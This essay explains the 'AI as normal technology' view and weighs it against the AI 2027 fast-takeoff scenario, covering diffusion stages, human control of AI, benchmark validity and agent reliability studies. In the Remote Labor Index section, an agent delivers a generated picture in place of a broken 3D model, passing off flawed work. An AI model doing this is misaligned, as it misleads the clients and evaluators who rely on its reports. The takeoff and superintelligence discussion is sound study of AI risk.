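# AI as Normal Technology: What a Future of Slow Adoption Would Look Like

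## What the normal technology view claims and where it came from

The normal technology view is that artificial intelligence will change society gradually, over decades, through the same stages as earlier general-purpose technologies. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, spread across most of the economy and change how people organise work. The view is named after *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Kapoor is a doctoral candidate there. In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil*, which is also the title of their book, to *AI as Normal Technology*.

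Narayanan and Kapoor argued against the view of AI as something like a separate species, one that is highly autonomous and may soon be superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every kind of thinking. They set out to state a worldview and left most replies to counterarguments for later pieces.

### AI 2027 and the idea of a fast takeoff

The most detailed version of the opposing view had come out twelve days earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the timing was a coincidence, because their publication date depended on a symposium at the Institute.

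*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain. (Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.) In early 2026 OpenBrain's models speed up its work on better AI algorithms by 50 percent. In March 2027 they automate coding. The company runs 200,000 copies of a model that outperforms the best human programmers, and algorithmic progress quadruples. By June most of its human researchers have nothing useful to add. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) and releases a cheap version to the public. By September one copy of its newest model does AI research better than any human. The scenario reaches an AI vastly better than the best human researchers in November 2027 and superintelligence in December, according to a companion paper, *Takeoff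 Forecast* by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025). The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one.

The five authors considered this scenario plausible but faster than most of them expected. Eli Lifland, one of the five, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Even assuming coding is automated in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland put their median for superintelligence at April 2028, with an 80 percent interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

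Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, drives the story. If that goes well enough, the result is a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from the same group, a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI capabilities to take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits within 6 / (1 − 0.75) = 24 months, until some other limit stops the growth. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last, the tenth alone takes almost four years. The outcome depends on whether the AI systems get better at choosing research directions faster than new ideas get harder to find.

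In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, both author teams defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, faster and more cheaply. That includes learning on the job, adapting to new situations and working without supervision. They also agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all. In that event, the normal technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it cannot, because building it would require a long period of feedback from real-world use.

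### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things by "AI is normal technology". First, they describe today's AI as a tool and argue that picturing it as a humanlike intelligence explains its effects on society poorly. Second, they predict that transformative effects will take decades and that people and organisations will stay in control throughout. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Third, they prescribe treating AI as a tool that people can and should control. In policy, this means resilience, the capacity to adapt to unforeseen harms. They oppose drastic measures against superintelligence. In the slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argued that many of these measures would concentrate corporate and government power and leave society less resilient.

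Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can believe that companies will be slow to use AI and still worry about controlling it.

The prescription makes the prediction harder to test, though. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a future that depends partly on people choosing well. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary by Steve Newman that they reviewed in draft, contrasts this with AI 2027, whose authors predict choices they do not endorse. If firms rushed to remove humans from the loop and AI then spread abruptly, it would be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or firms had ignored the advice.

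In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their core thesis, that a long causal chain connects a rise in AI capability to an effect on society. Benefits and harms arrive when someone puts AI to use, so people have many places to intervene. Many of the limits on AI's power also lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology, and add that anyone who accepts it already holds the normal technology view.

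That seems too generous. Someone can agree that AI must pass through products, users and institutions before it matters, and still expect the whole process to take five years. The claim that it will take decades needs further evidence on how slow each step is and whether better AI can shorten it.

### Four stages, and one example

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development of AI into two stages, invention and innovation, and its spread into two more, adoption and diffusion. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods and models that make AI more capable. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications from those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology. *Diffusion* is the wider process in which use spreads and deepens, including changes to firms, norms and laws.

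In his slides, Narayanan follows one example through the sequence. It starts with the invention of the large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text and code. Researchers measure invention with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

Innovation turns a model into a product that a programmer can work with, such as an AI code editor. The appropriate measure then becomes the uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without the tool. The main difficulty is the gap between capability and reliability. Reliability is how consistently and safely a system performs, as distinct from its average score. An editor that gets nine changes out of ten right may do well on a benchmark and still save little time if its user has to check all ten to find the bad one.

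People then have to adopt the tool. In Narayanan's example, individuals start to create simple apps with the editor, and surveys can measure how many do. Users need time to learn what the tool is good for, and safety concerns hold some of them back.

The last step in the example is "extreme personalization", presumably a world in which households and offices routinely commission their own software. This step is measured with economic indicators, since counting users would reveal little about it. An accounts department that ran on home-made programs would need someone to maintain them and rules about who is responsible for their errors, and one keen employee could not arrange either alone.

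Narayanan's labels for the stages vary between versions, but the order of events stays the same. In the slides, diffusion covers both early adoption and a later "adaptation." In an interview with O'Reilly, he called the third stage diffusion and the fourth adaptation, and said adaptation takes the most time.

Deployment means making a capability available to users, and it is now almost instantaneous. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster by removing one bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps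 become. If writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 60 percent as long as before.

AI 2027 applies the same reasoning to AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress as a whole only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret them. So both camps believe in bottlenecks, but they disagree about whether AI systems will soon be able to clear them.

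The stages also feed back into one another. Newman's summary contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took two decades because engineers had to show that each improvement worked on real roads before they could collect the data for the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to resemble driving more than chess. This claim is about how fast *capabilities* will improve, and even if it is wrong, the other half of the view could still be right. If laboratories learned to train excellent models with hardly any feedback from users, invention would speed up, but people would still have to build the products, learn to use them and rewrite the rules.

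### What "normal" does not mean

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people found it disappointing, and interest in the essay rose. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this strange. They wrote in the guide that they expected effects to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and that their view had never depended on capabilities "hit[ting] a wall". Neither a weak model release nor a breakthrough the next day would therefore be evidence for or against it. If anything, they counted GPT-5 as a success, because it chose automatically when to use a thinking model, which brought a neglected capability to ordinary users.

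This makes the view hard to refute with news about models alone. But in a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

They describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they don't try to predict what comes after it. In the joint piece with the AI 2027 authors, they accepted that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also wrote that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones. Yet they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

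Narayanan and Kapoor count even a technology as important as electricity as normal, and they say their expectations about AI's effect on labour are at the more aggressive end of the range among economists. They write that *AI as Technology* would have been the better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

"Normal" also does not mean predictable. Few observers foresaw how many people would take up AI companions, or that some users would develop what the press called "AI psychosis", while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not happened when the guide was published. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, which proved remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he has acknowledged, largely wrong about its social effects. This is only one forecaster's record, but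 it fits their claim that social effects arise from how people and technology interact, and that nobody can predict them from the technology alone.

### Intellectual debts

The four stages adapt diffusion-of-innovations theory, which the American sociologist Everett Rogers popularized in a 1962 book. Rogers studied how new practices spread from a few early adopters to the majority, typically slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopt them. The more recent influence is the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about competition between states. Ding argues that a general-purpose technology most benefits the country that spreads it widely through its economy, which need not be the country that invented it. Narayanan and Kapoor credit him for the diagram that opens their argument about speed.

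Newman grants that history favours the normal technology view, since personal computers, the internet and smartphones all arrived amid grand predictions and spread in the ordinary way. But this argument depends on how closely AI resembles those technologies. None of them could do everything a person can do, and those who expect a fast takeoff think AI eventually will.

Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding the framework into a book. In September 2025, they planned to finish it in late 2026 for publication in 2027.

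## How its authors describe the future, and why they give no dates

Part II of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how people and AI might divide work in the more advanced world that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In that world, people stay in charge and spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI.

In his World Bank slides, Narayanan predicts that most tasks will eventually consist of specification, or spelling out what an AI system should do, and AI control, which includes supervising the system and checking its results. An insurance claims handler, for example, might spend the day deciding which kinds of claims the system may settle alone and reviewing the ones it got wrong.

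Narayanan points out that the Industrial Revolution also redefined work almost completely. He also compares AI to the internet, which most knowledge work now runs through, something that would have sounded crazy when the internet was new. Yet the internet had only small effects on productivity, it decimated some professions while helping people in the vast majority of jobs, and these changes took a few decades. For AI, he expects that "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." The internet's effect on accounting partly illustrates this, since accountants use quite different tools from those of 1985 but still answer to clients.

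Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately limit their description of the future. They write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They think they are in the same position.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for people staying in charge of such capable systems by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that power is the thing to measure, rather than intelligence. People who worry about superintelligence often place animals, humans and future machines on a single scale of intelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure intelligence that way across species.

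On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor argued that even capable AI systems can gain real-world power only through the choices of people and institutions. An AI system might draft a better tax code, for instance, but a legislature would still have to pass it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He writes that real power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, though games like Diplomacy and Go lead people to expect the cleverest strategist to win. His example is Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate.

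Patel also cites a finding that could count against Narayanan and Kapoor. According to the economist Garett Jones, a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, but a nation's average IQ, a contested statistic, is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. Thousands of AI systems working together may be more like a nation than like one clever person.

The Ezra Klein Show also used this distinction as the title of its 9 October interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Klein asked whether AI is a kind of alien mind, to which no historical analogy applies, or is similar enough to past technologies that society can use them as a guide.

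But an intelligent system might acquire power by persuading the people who hold it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, one of the AI 2027 authors, expects AI companies that have superintelligence to use it to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape. He also thinks people hand decisions to AI more casually than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. When the Trump administration announced tariffs in April 2025, several media outlets reported that the rates matched what popular chatbots recommended. The government denied having used AI but would not say who had done the calculation. So the distinction between intelligence and power protects people only if AI does not become far more persuasive than they are and they are careful about what they delegate.

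### What limits human ability

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become far more persuasive than people, because they do not think biology is what limits human ability. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, Narayanan said that compared with a time traveller from the ancient past, people today are superintelligent. Their biology is no better, but they have learned far more and have far better tools. AI is one of those tools, so improvements in AI make people more capable too. He therefore thinks the contest that matters is between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone, and that people can win it.

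In his slides, he sorts the limits on human performance into three kinds. In chess the limit is computation, so a machine that calculates faster wins easily. Writing has intrinsic limits, presumably because extra calculation can improve a good essay only so far. Medical research is limited by knowledge, which researchers have to collect from patients. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. In the keynote, he added that chaos makes it mathematically impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, and that a surprising number of tasks are similar.

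In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor base two predictions on this argument. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Alexander agrees that no forecaster can eliminate all error, but he sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. Anyone who had set the limit at the best performance of their time would have been wrong. In 1980, he writes, professional pundits would have looked like the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better than the previous best, and later the forecasting site Metaculus found ways of weighting a crowd's forecasts that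 beat individuals.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant that forecasting accuracy has a fixed limit. Better polls and better training improve forecasts, and AI may help with both. They argued that forecasting involves fairly simple computation, so a skilled team with ordinary tools can extract almost all the useful information from the available data.

This reply defends the claim about biology but weakens the prediction. If people can use any AI they like, they can always submit the AI's own forecast, so they need never do worse than the AI. The more important question is whether the person still adds anything to that forecast.

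### Crane operators

Narayanan describes future work most fully in the keynote, where he compares knowledge workers to crane or forklift operators. A crane does the lifting while a person controls it, and he expects cognitive work to be divided the same way, with the person's whole job being to operate, understand and control the machine. He thinks this is already true in software engineering, where AI agents do much of the coding but people still decide what to build and are responsible for the result.

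AI is much better at tasks whose results can be clearly tested. Technical skills tend to fit that description, but judgement about what is worth doing doesn't, so Narayanan expects effort to shift from building things to evaluating them. He compares this to shipping. In a rowing boat, the people who row also steer, but engines replaced the rowing, and large modern ships have dozens of specialised jobs in deciding where to go and how to get there. He suggests that perhaps half the papers at a conference like ICML should be about evaluation, though he admits he is just throwing out a number.

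Narayanan wants people to keep some work even if AI could do it. He argues that if researchers automate peer review, they give AI systems control over the direction of research. He also expects science to need new specialists who extract human understanding from the solutions that AI finds. He rejects the common thought experiment in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people, and the only worry is whether those systems have the right values. He considers that world already dystopian, whatever values the AI has.

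Narayanan calls his hopeful alternative "co-superintelligence", in which people keep using AI to extend what they can do. To do this himself, he spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working. He also tries to master a task before using AI for it, so that he doesn't lose what little skill he has. A professor can set aside ten hours a week, but most employees would need an employer willing to pay for them.

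The picture also depends on evaluation staying hard to automate. Narayanan's group has found that the reliability of AI agents has improved much less than their accuracy, which is a good reason to keep a person in control for now. The finding is weaker evidence about 2040, because if AI systems learn to judge work as well as they produce it, they may no longer need that person. Narayanan told his audience that the future he described was not guaranteed, but that it was the one he wanted to work towards.

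### The request for a scenario

The AI 2027 authors have often asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and the two reply that it will look pretty much like the world in 2025. When asked about 2035, 2045, or whatever year the transformation is supposed to have happened by, Narayanan and Kapoor offer no concrete scenario, which the AI 2027 authors see as a defect. They answer that this kind of forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview", meaning the worldview of AI 2027.

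Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates because they don't believe that any single process drives nearly everything else. In AI 2027, the acceleration of AI research does, so an estimate of its speed gives dates for the rest. In the keynote, Narayanan said that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, because the economic effects depend on what people do with AI afterwards. Human, institutional and political choices could lead to radically different futures, and Narayanan and Kapoor even include AI 2027 among them.

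Institutional change is particularly hard to date. Narayanan and Kapoor write that users tend to change their habits slowly but predictably, whereas reform of sclerotic institutions is much more uncertain. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost. They add that even if people kept adopting only the AI of 2025, its social effects three to five years later would be "anyone's guess".

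The argument from choice seems too weak to me if "meaningful" is taken literally. An open future is a reason to write several scenarios, and AI 2027 has two endings.

 

Narayanan and Kapoor do give some dates. Narayanan said in the keynote that people will have fundamentally reorganised work "a couple of decades from now", and the joint article contains a forecast that people will keep their edge in many jobs for at least 50 years. But they refuse to write a sequence of dated events, which other writers have since attempted on similar assumptions.

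### What happened to "What 2026 Looks Like"

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that social effects are harder to predict than technology. Their evidence is a forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo (2021) published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo complained that most stories are written backwards, by authors who already know the ending. He instead wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. The result was the most realistic future history he could manage at the time, and he intended to carry on until the story reached something like utopia or extinction.

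In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the results with him. He had expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of models that call on one another and review one another's work. All of these arrived in roughly the years he gave. He was also right that training a leading model would cost more than $100 million by 2023, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. His technical mistakes were smaller. He thought companies would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. He also expected a chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse.

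Kokotajlo did much worse on politics. In his story, AI propaganda and censorship grew so much between 2024 and 2026 that Western liberals and conservatives ended up using entirely separate technology. He accepts he was probably wrong, though he is very unsure how much covert influence there has been. Part of his explanation is that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using moderation to favour the left, and he assumed they would do the same with AI. Instead the practice became uncool and some of the companies switched to supporting Trump, which he could not have foreseen just by thinking about language models.

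This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but they go too far when they write that his predictions about social impacts were overall not even directionally correct. He predicted the American restrictions on selling chips to China, a political decision, although he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026. He now puts the number in the billions and thinks that, if anything, he slightly underestimated how far AI would spread.

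He was wrong about political culture and roughly right, or a little cautious, about use. The essay is therefore good evidence that nobody can foresee what AI will do to public debate, but much weaker evidence that nobody can put dates on adoption. Adoption matters more here because the normal technology view is largely a claim about how use spreads.

Alexander draws the opposite lesson from the same essay. In *Introducing AI 2027*, he cites it as a reason to take Kokotajlo's newer scenario seriously, though he admits it was wrong about propaganda, chips and Diplomacy. Kokotajlo is more careful, and told Collier that AI 2027 looked fewer years ahead but covered more technological transitions, which probably made it harder to get right.

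Kokotajlo also defends scenarios that turn out partly wrong. Writing one can expose a hole in the plot, or show that a future that seemed absurd could come about through plausible steps. It can also raise new questions. He only thought to ask how chatbots would come to talk about their feelings when his story reached that point. Narayanan and Kapoor could get these benefits from a scenario without believing its dates.

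### Whether anything could refute the view

Alexander complains that the AI 2027 team never got Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any particular date. They compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, and electrification came 50 to 100 years after that, so he guesses they might have a similar gap in mind, but he can't tell whether they would accept 25 years or 200. The difference matters for long-term planning, such as designing a pension system. The lack of dates also makes the forecast hard to test, because a prediction that change will take decades can be wrong for a long time before anyone can disprove it.

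Narayanan and Kapoor did, however, include predictions in the essay, such as those on forecasting and persuasion, to help test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, reported that Narayanan would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26, a period that ends this month.

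Narayanan and Kapoor would also rather measure the present than predict the future. In September 2025 they planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for agents that become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think capability is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, so the arrival of such agents would not refute them. But it would allow a fair test. If agents could do most of the work in a field and the field then changed within two years, the barriers they describe would have failed there. They accept that their ideas depend on one another, and that if they are wrong they will probably be "wrong wholesale".

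### Objections to the word "normal"

In *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a critic accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about unreliable systems and slow organisations, but objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Change can be slow and still extreme, as in Narayanan's own prediction of a near-total redefinition of work.

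Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, thinks the word "normal" concedes too much to the industry. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on 23 November, Watters (2026) asks whether AI has begun to work as advertised since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil*, or whether people have just got used to the deception. She argues that calling AI normal places it in a story in which technology always moves in one direction, called progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that scientists and engineers serve the interests of owners and government agencies while presenting themselves as neutral. Watters says the public has a choice about AI, despite being told that it doesn't.

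Watters allows that this reading may be ungenerous, and in one respect it is, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and Narayanan told the ICML audience to set clear boundaries on what AI does. But Watters has a point about the limits of that choice. Narayanan also said in the keynote that the barriers to economically transformative AI will gradually fall and that "we will definitely get there", and his slides advise governments to promote diffusion. These statements fit badly with the claim that human choices leave the future too open for scenarios. They also offer little to a school board that wants to keep AI out of its classrooms permanently.

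## From a capable model to a dependable product

In the normal technology view, the first delay is between a model succeeding at a task in a test and a company selling a product that people can rely on to do the same task. This delay comes before anyone decides whether to adopt AI. Part of it is only apparent, because the test may not have measured what the job requires.

### What an exam measures

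A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with the bar exam, which most American lawyers have to pass before they can practise. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent of test takers, but this is little evidence of whether it could do a lawyer's work. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan points out that lawyers don't answer bar exam questions all day. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models retrieve easily, and gives less weight to practical skills, which are much harder to test in a standard format.

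A better exam would only partly solve this. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to grade because each request has a correct answer. Preparing a court filing is harder to grade because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy, yet automating filings would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble professional work.

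Even a test on the real task can mislead. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

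### How errors add up

A product usually has to get many steps right. If a task requires n steps and each independently succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. An agent (an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions) that is 99 percent reliable per step completes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent of the time if it is 99.9 percent reliable per step.

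At 99 percent reliability per step, the chance of completing a task falls below one half at 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent, at 693. Reducing the error rate tenfold therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though it would add only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a benchmark of single steps. So a product can stay useless through years of progress and then become useful quite suddenly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system for much longer tasks, which splits the work into the smallest possible pieces so that an agent can focus on one step at a time. This requires knowing what the pieces are, which is easier for a payroll run than for a vague brief from a client.

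*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a study by the evaluation group METR, estimated the length of task that each agent could complete with 50 percent success, measured by how long the task takes a human. At 80 percent success, the tasks they could complete were four to six times shorter.

That is a bigger drop than simple compounding predicts. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has a constant risk of decaying. The 80 percent length would then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50 percent length. Ord now thinks the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that data of this kind can't show such a decline. Suppose an agent has a high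 constant risk on some kinds of task and a low one on others. Nearly all the long tasks it completes will be of the low-risk kind, so its average risk will seem to decline even though the risk stays constant within each run. Researchers have to run the same task many times to tell the difference.

### Mistakes that agents repair

The formula p^n also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail, but agents can notice and fix mistakes. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 54.8 percent of their errors in computer-use tasks and 32.8 percent in web tasks. If an agent with 99 percent success per step independently repaired 54.8 percent of its errors, it would complete 100 steps about 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent without repairs. Newer models may recover more often. On tasks where every model tested made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered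 from 64.4 percent of them and the older Claude 3.7 from 43.8 percent.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) is less encouraging. After a first mistake, 69.5 percent of runs never recovered to solve the task. In software engineering, 40.4 percent of steps right after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0 percent of steps after a correct one. The two papers are compatible because a run can contain several errors, and one uncorrected error can make it fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors don't occur at random. Hard tasks cause more of them, so some of the clustering may reflect task difficulty rather than one mistake leading to another.

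In the model from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent's survival over a long run depends mainly on how often it detects an error and recovers. Developers can raise that rate without a better language model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that success on long tasks depends less and less on the language model and increasingly on the "harness", the software around it that catches failures and divides up the work. In the four-stage framework, improving the harness is innovation rather than invention.

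### Two products with 70 percent accuracy

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan explains that 70 percent accuracy can mean two different things for an agent. The agent might always succeed on 70 percent of tasks and always fail on the rest, in which case a firm can give it only the tasks it can do. Or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing on any task, which would make it close to useless without supervision. None of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguished between these two cases.

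*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measured reliability by running every task five times. Narayanan is also an author, so he and Kapoor were testing their own thesis. The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It uses two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

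They defined twelve metrics and grouped them into four dimensions. The names below come from Narayanan's talk; the paper calls calibration "predictability" and operational safety "safety".

| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low in all models; agents often fail tasks they have solved before |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail | Most models cope with faults, but many still stumble over rewording |
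| Calibration | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Confidence now matches average success better, but on GAIA agents are no better at picking out their own failures |
| Operational safety | Had an AI judge look for broken rules and rate the harm | Far fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

Narayanan says that over about 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues describe the reliability gains as moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA uses the open web, which is less orderly than τ-bench's simulated airline.

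The two 70 percent products differ widely on the consistency metric, which averages (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that either always succeeds or always fails on each task scores 1. An agent with a 70 percent chance of success on every task scores 0.16 and would succeed five times in a row on only 17 percent of tasks.

But the formula also gives a perfect consistency score to an agent that fails every time. If a new model goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, but the formula may also be part of the reason. Other features of the index hold down the overall score. It leaves out safety, which improved markedly, because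 averaging could hide rare disasters. It includes resistance to technical faults, which was already near its maximum, and it penalises agents for reaching the right answer by a different route each time. The finding that agents are inconsistent seems solid to me, but the figure of five or ten points depends a lot on how the researchers built the index.

Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that a good enough model would automatically be reliable. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but no current model is close to that on realistic tasks.

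How much reliability a product needs depends on who checks its work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate an assistant that is wrong one time in ten, but an airline can't let an agent with that error rate issue refunds unsupervised. Narayanan says that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without human supervision.

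### The Remote Labor Index

The strongest evidence that the gap is closing comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test with much better construct validity than the bar exam. *Remote Labor Index* uses 240 projects that professionals had completed, including animations, product designs, floor plans and data analyses. Most were bought from freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent gets the original brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

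In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5.5 then reached 21.25 percent in the ranking by Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026, and the results table in its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3 percent.

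Better harnesses contributed to the rise. For the 15.8 percent result, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 a project, not far below the median price of the human work.

The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. This is evidence against the idea that errors simply compound over a longer project. Current models can finish some coding tasks that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

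The index leaves out some of the difficulty of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, so no agent has to deal with one who changes their mind halfway. Failures can also be hard to see. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A customer who couldn't open the 3D file might have been fooled. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent.

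For self-contained digital projects, the gap between doing well on a test and producing work a client would accept is closing fast. The evidence on dependability is weaker and older. GPT-5.5 is among the newest models in the Princeton study, so the study predates most of the rise on the index. The index does not measure whether an agent that completes 41 percent of projects would complete the same ones again. If it would, firms could learn which jobs to hand over. Otherwise, they would have to check every project and redo more than half of them.

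### Learning through use

Narayanan and Kapoor expect turning a capable model into a dependable product to be slow because products improve through use. Narayanan writes in his slides that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. Their main example is self-driving cars, where data from the road improved the technology, which allowed more driving and produced more data. Each round could be only somewhat larger than the last, because putting many unproven cars on the road would have been dangerous.

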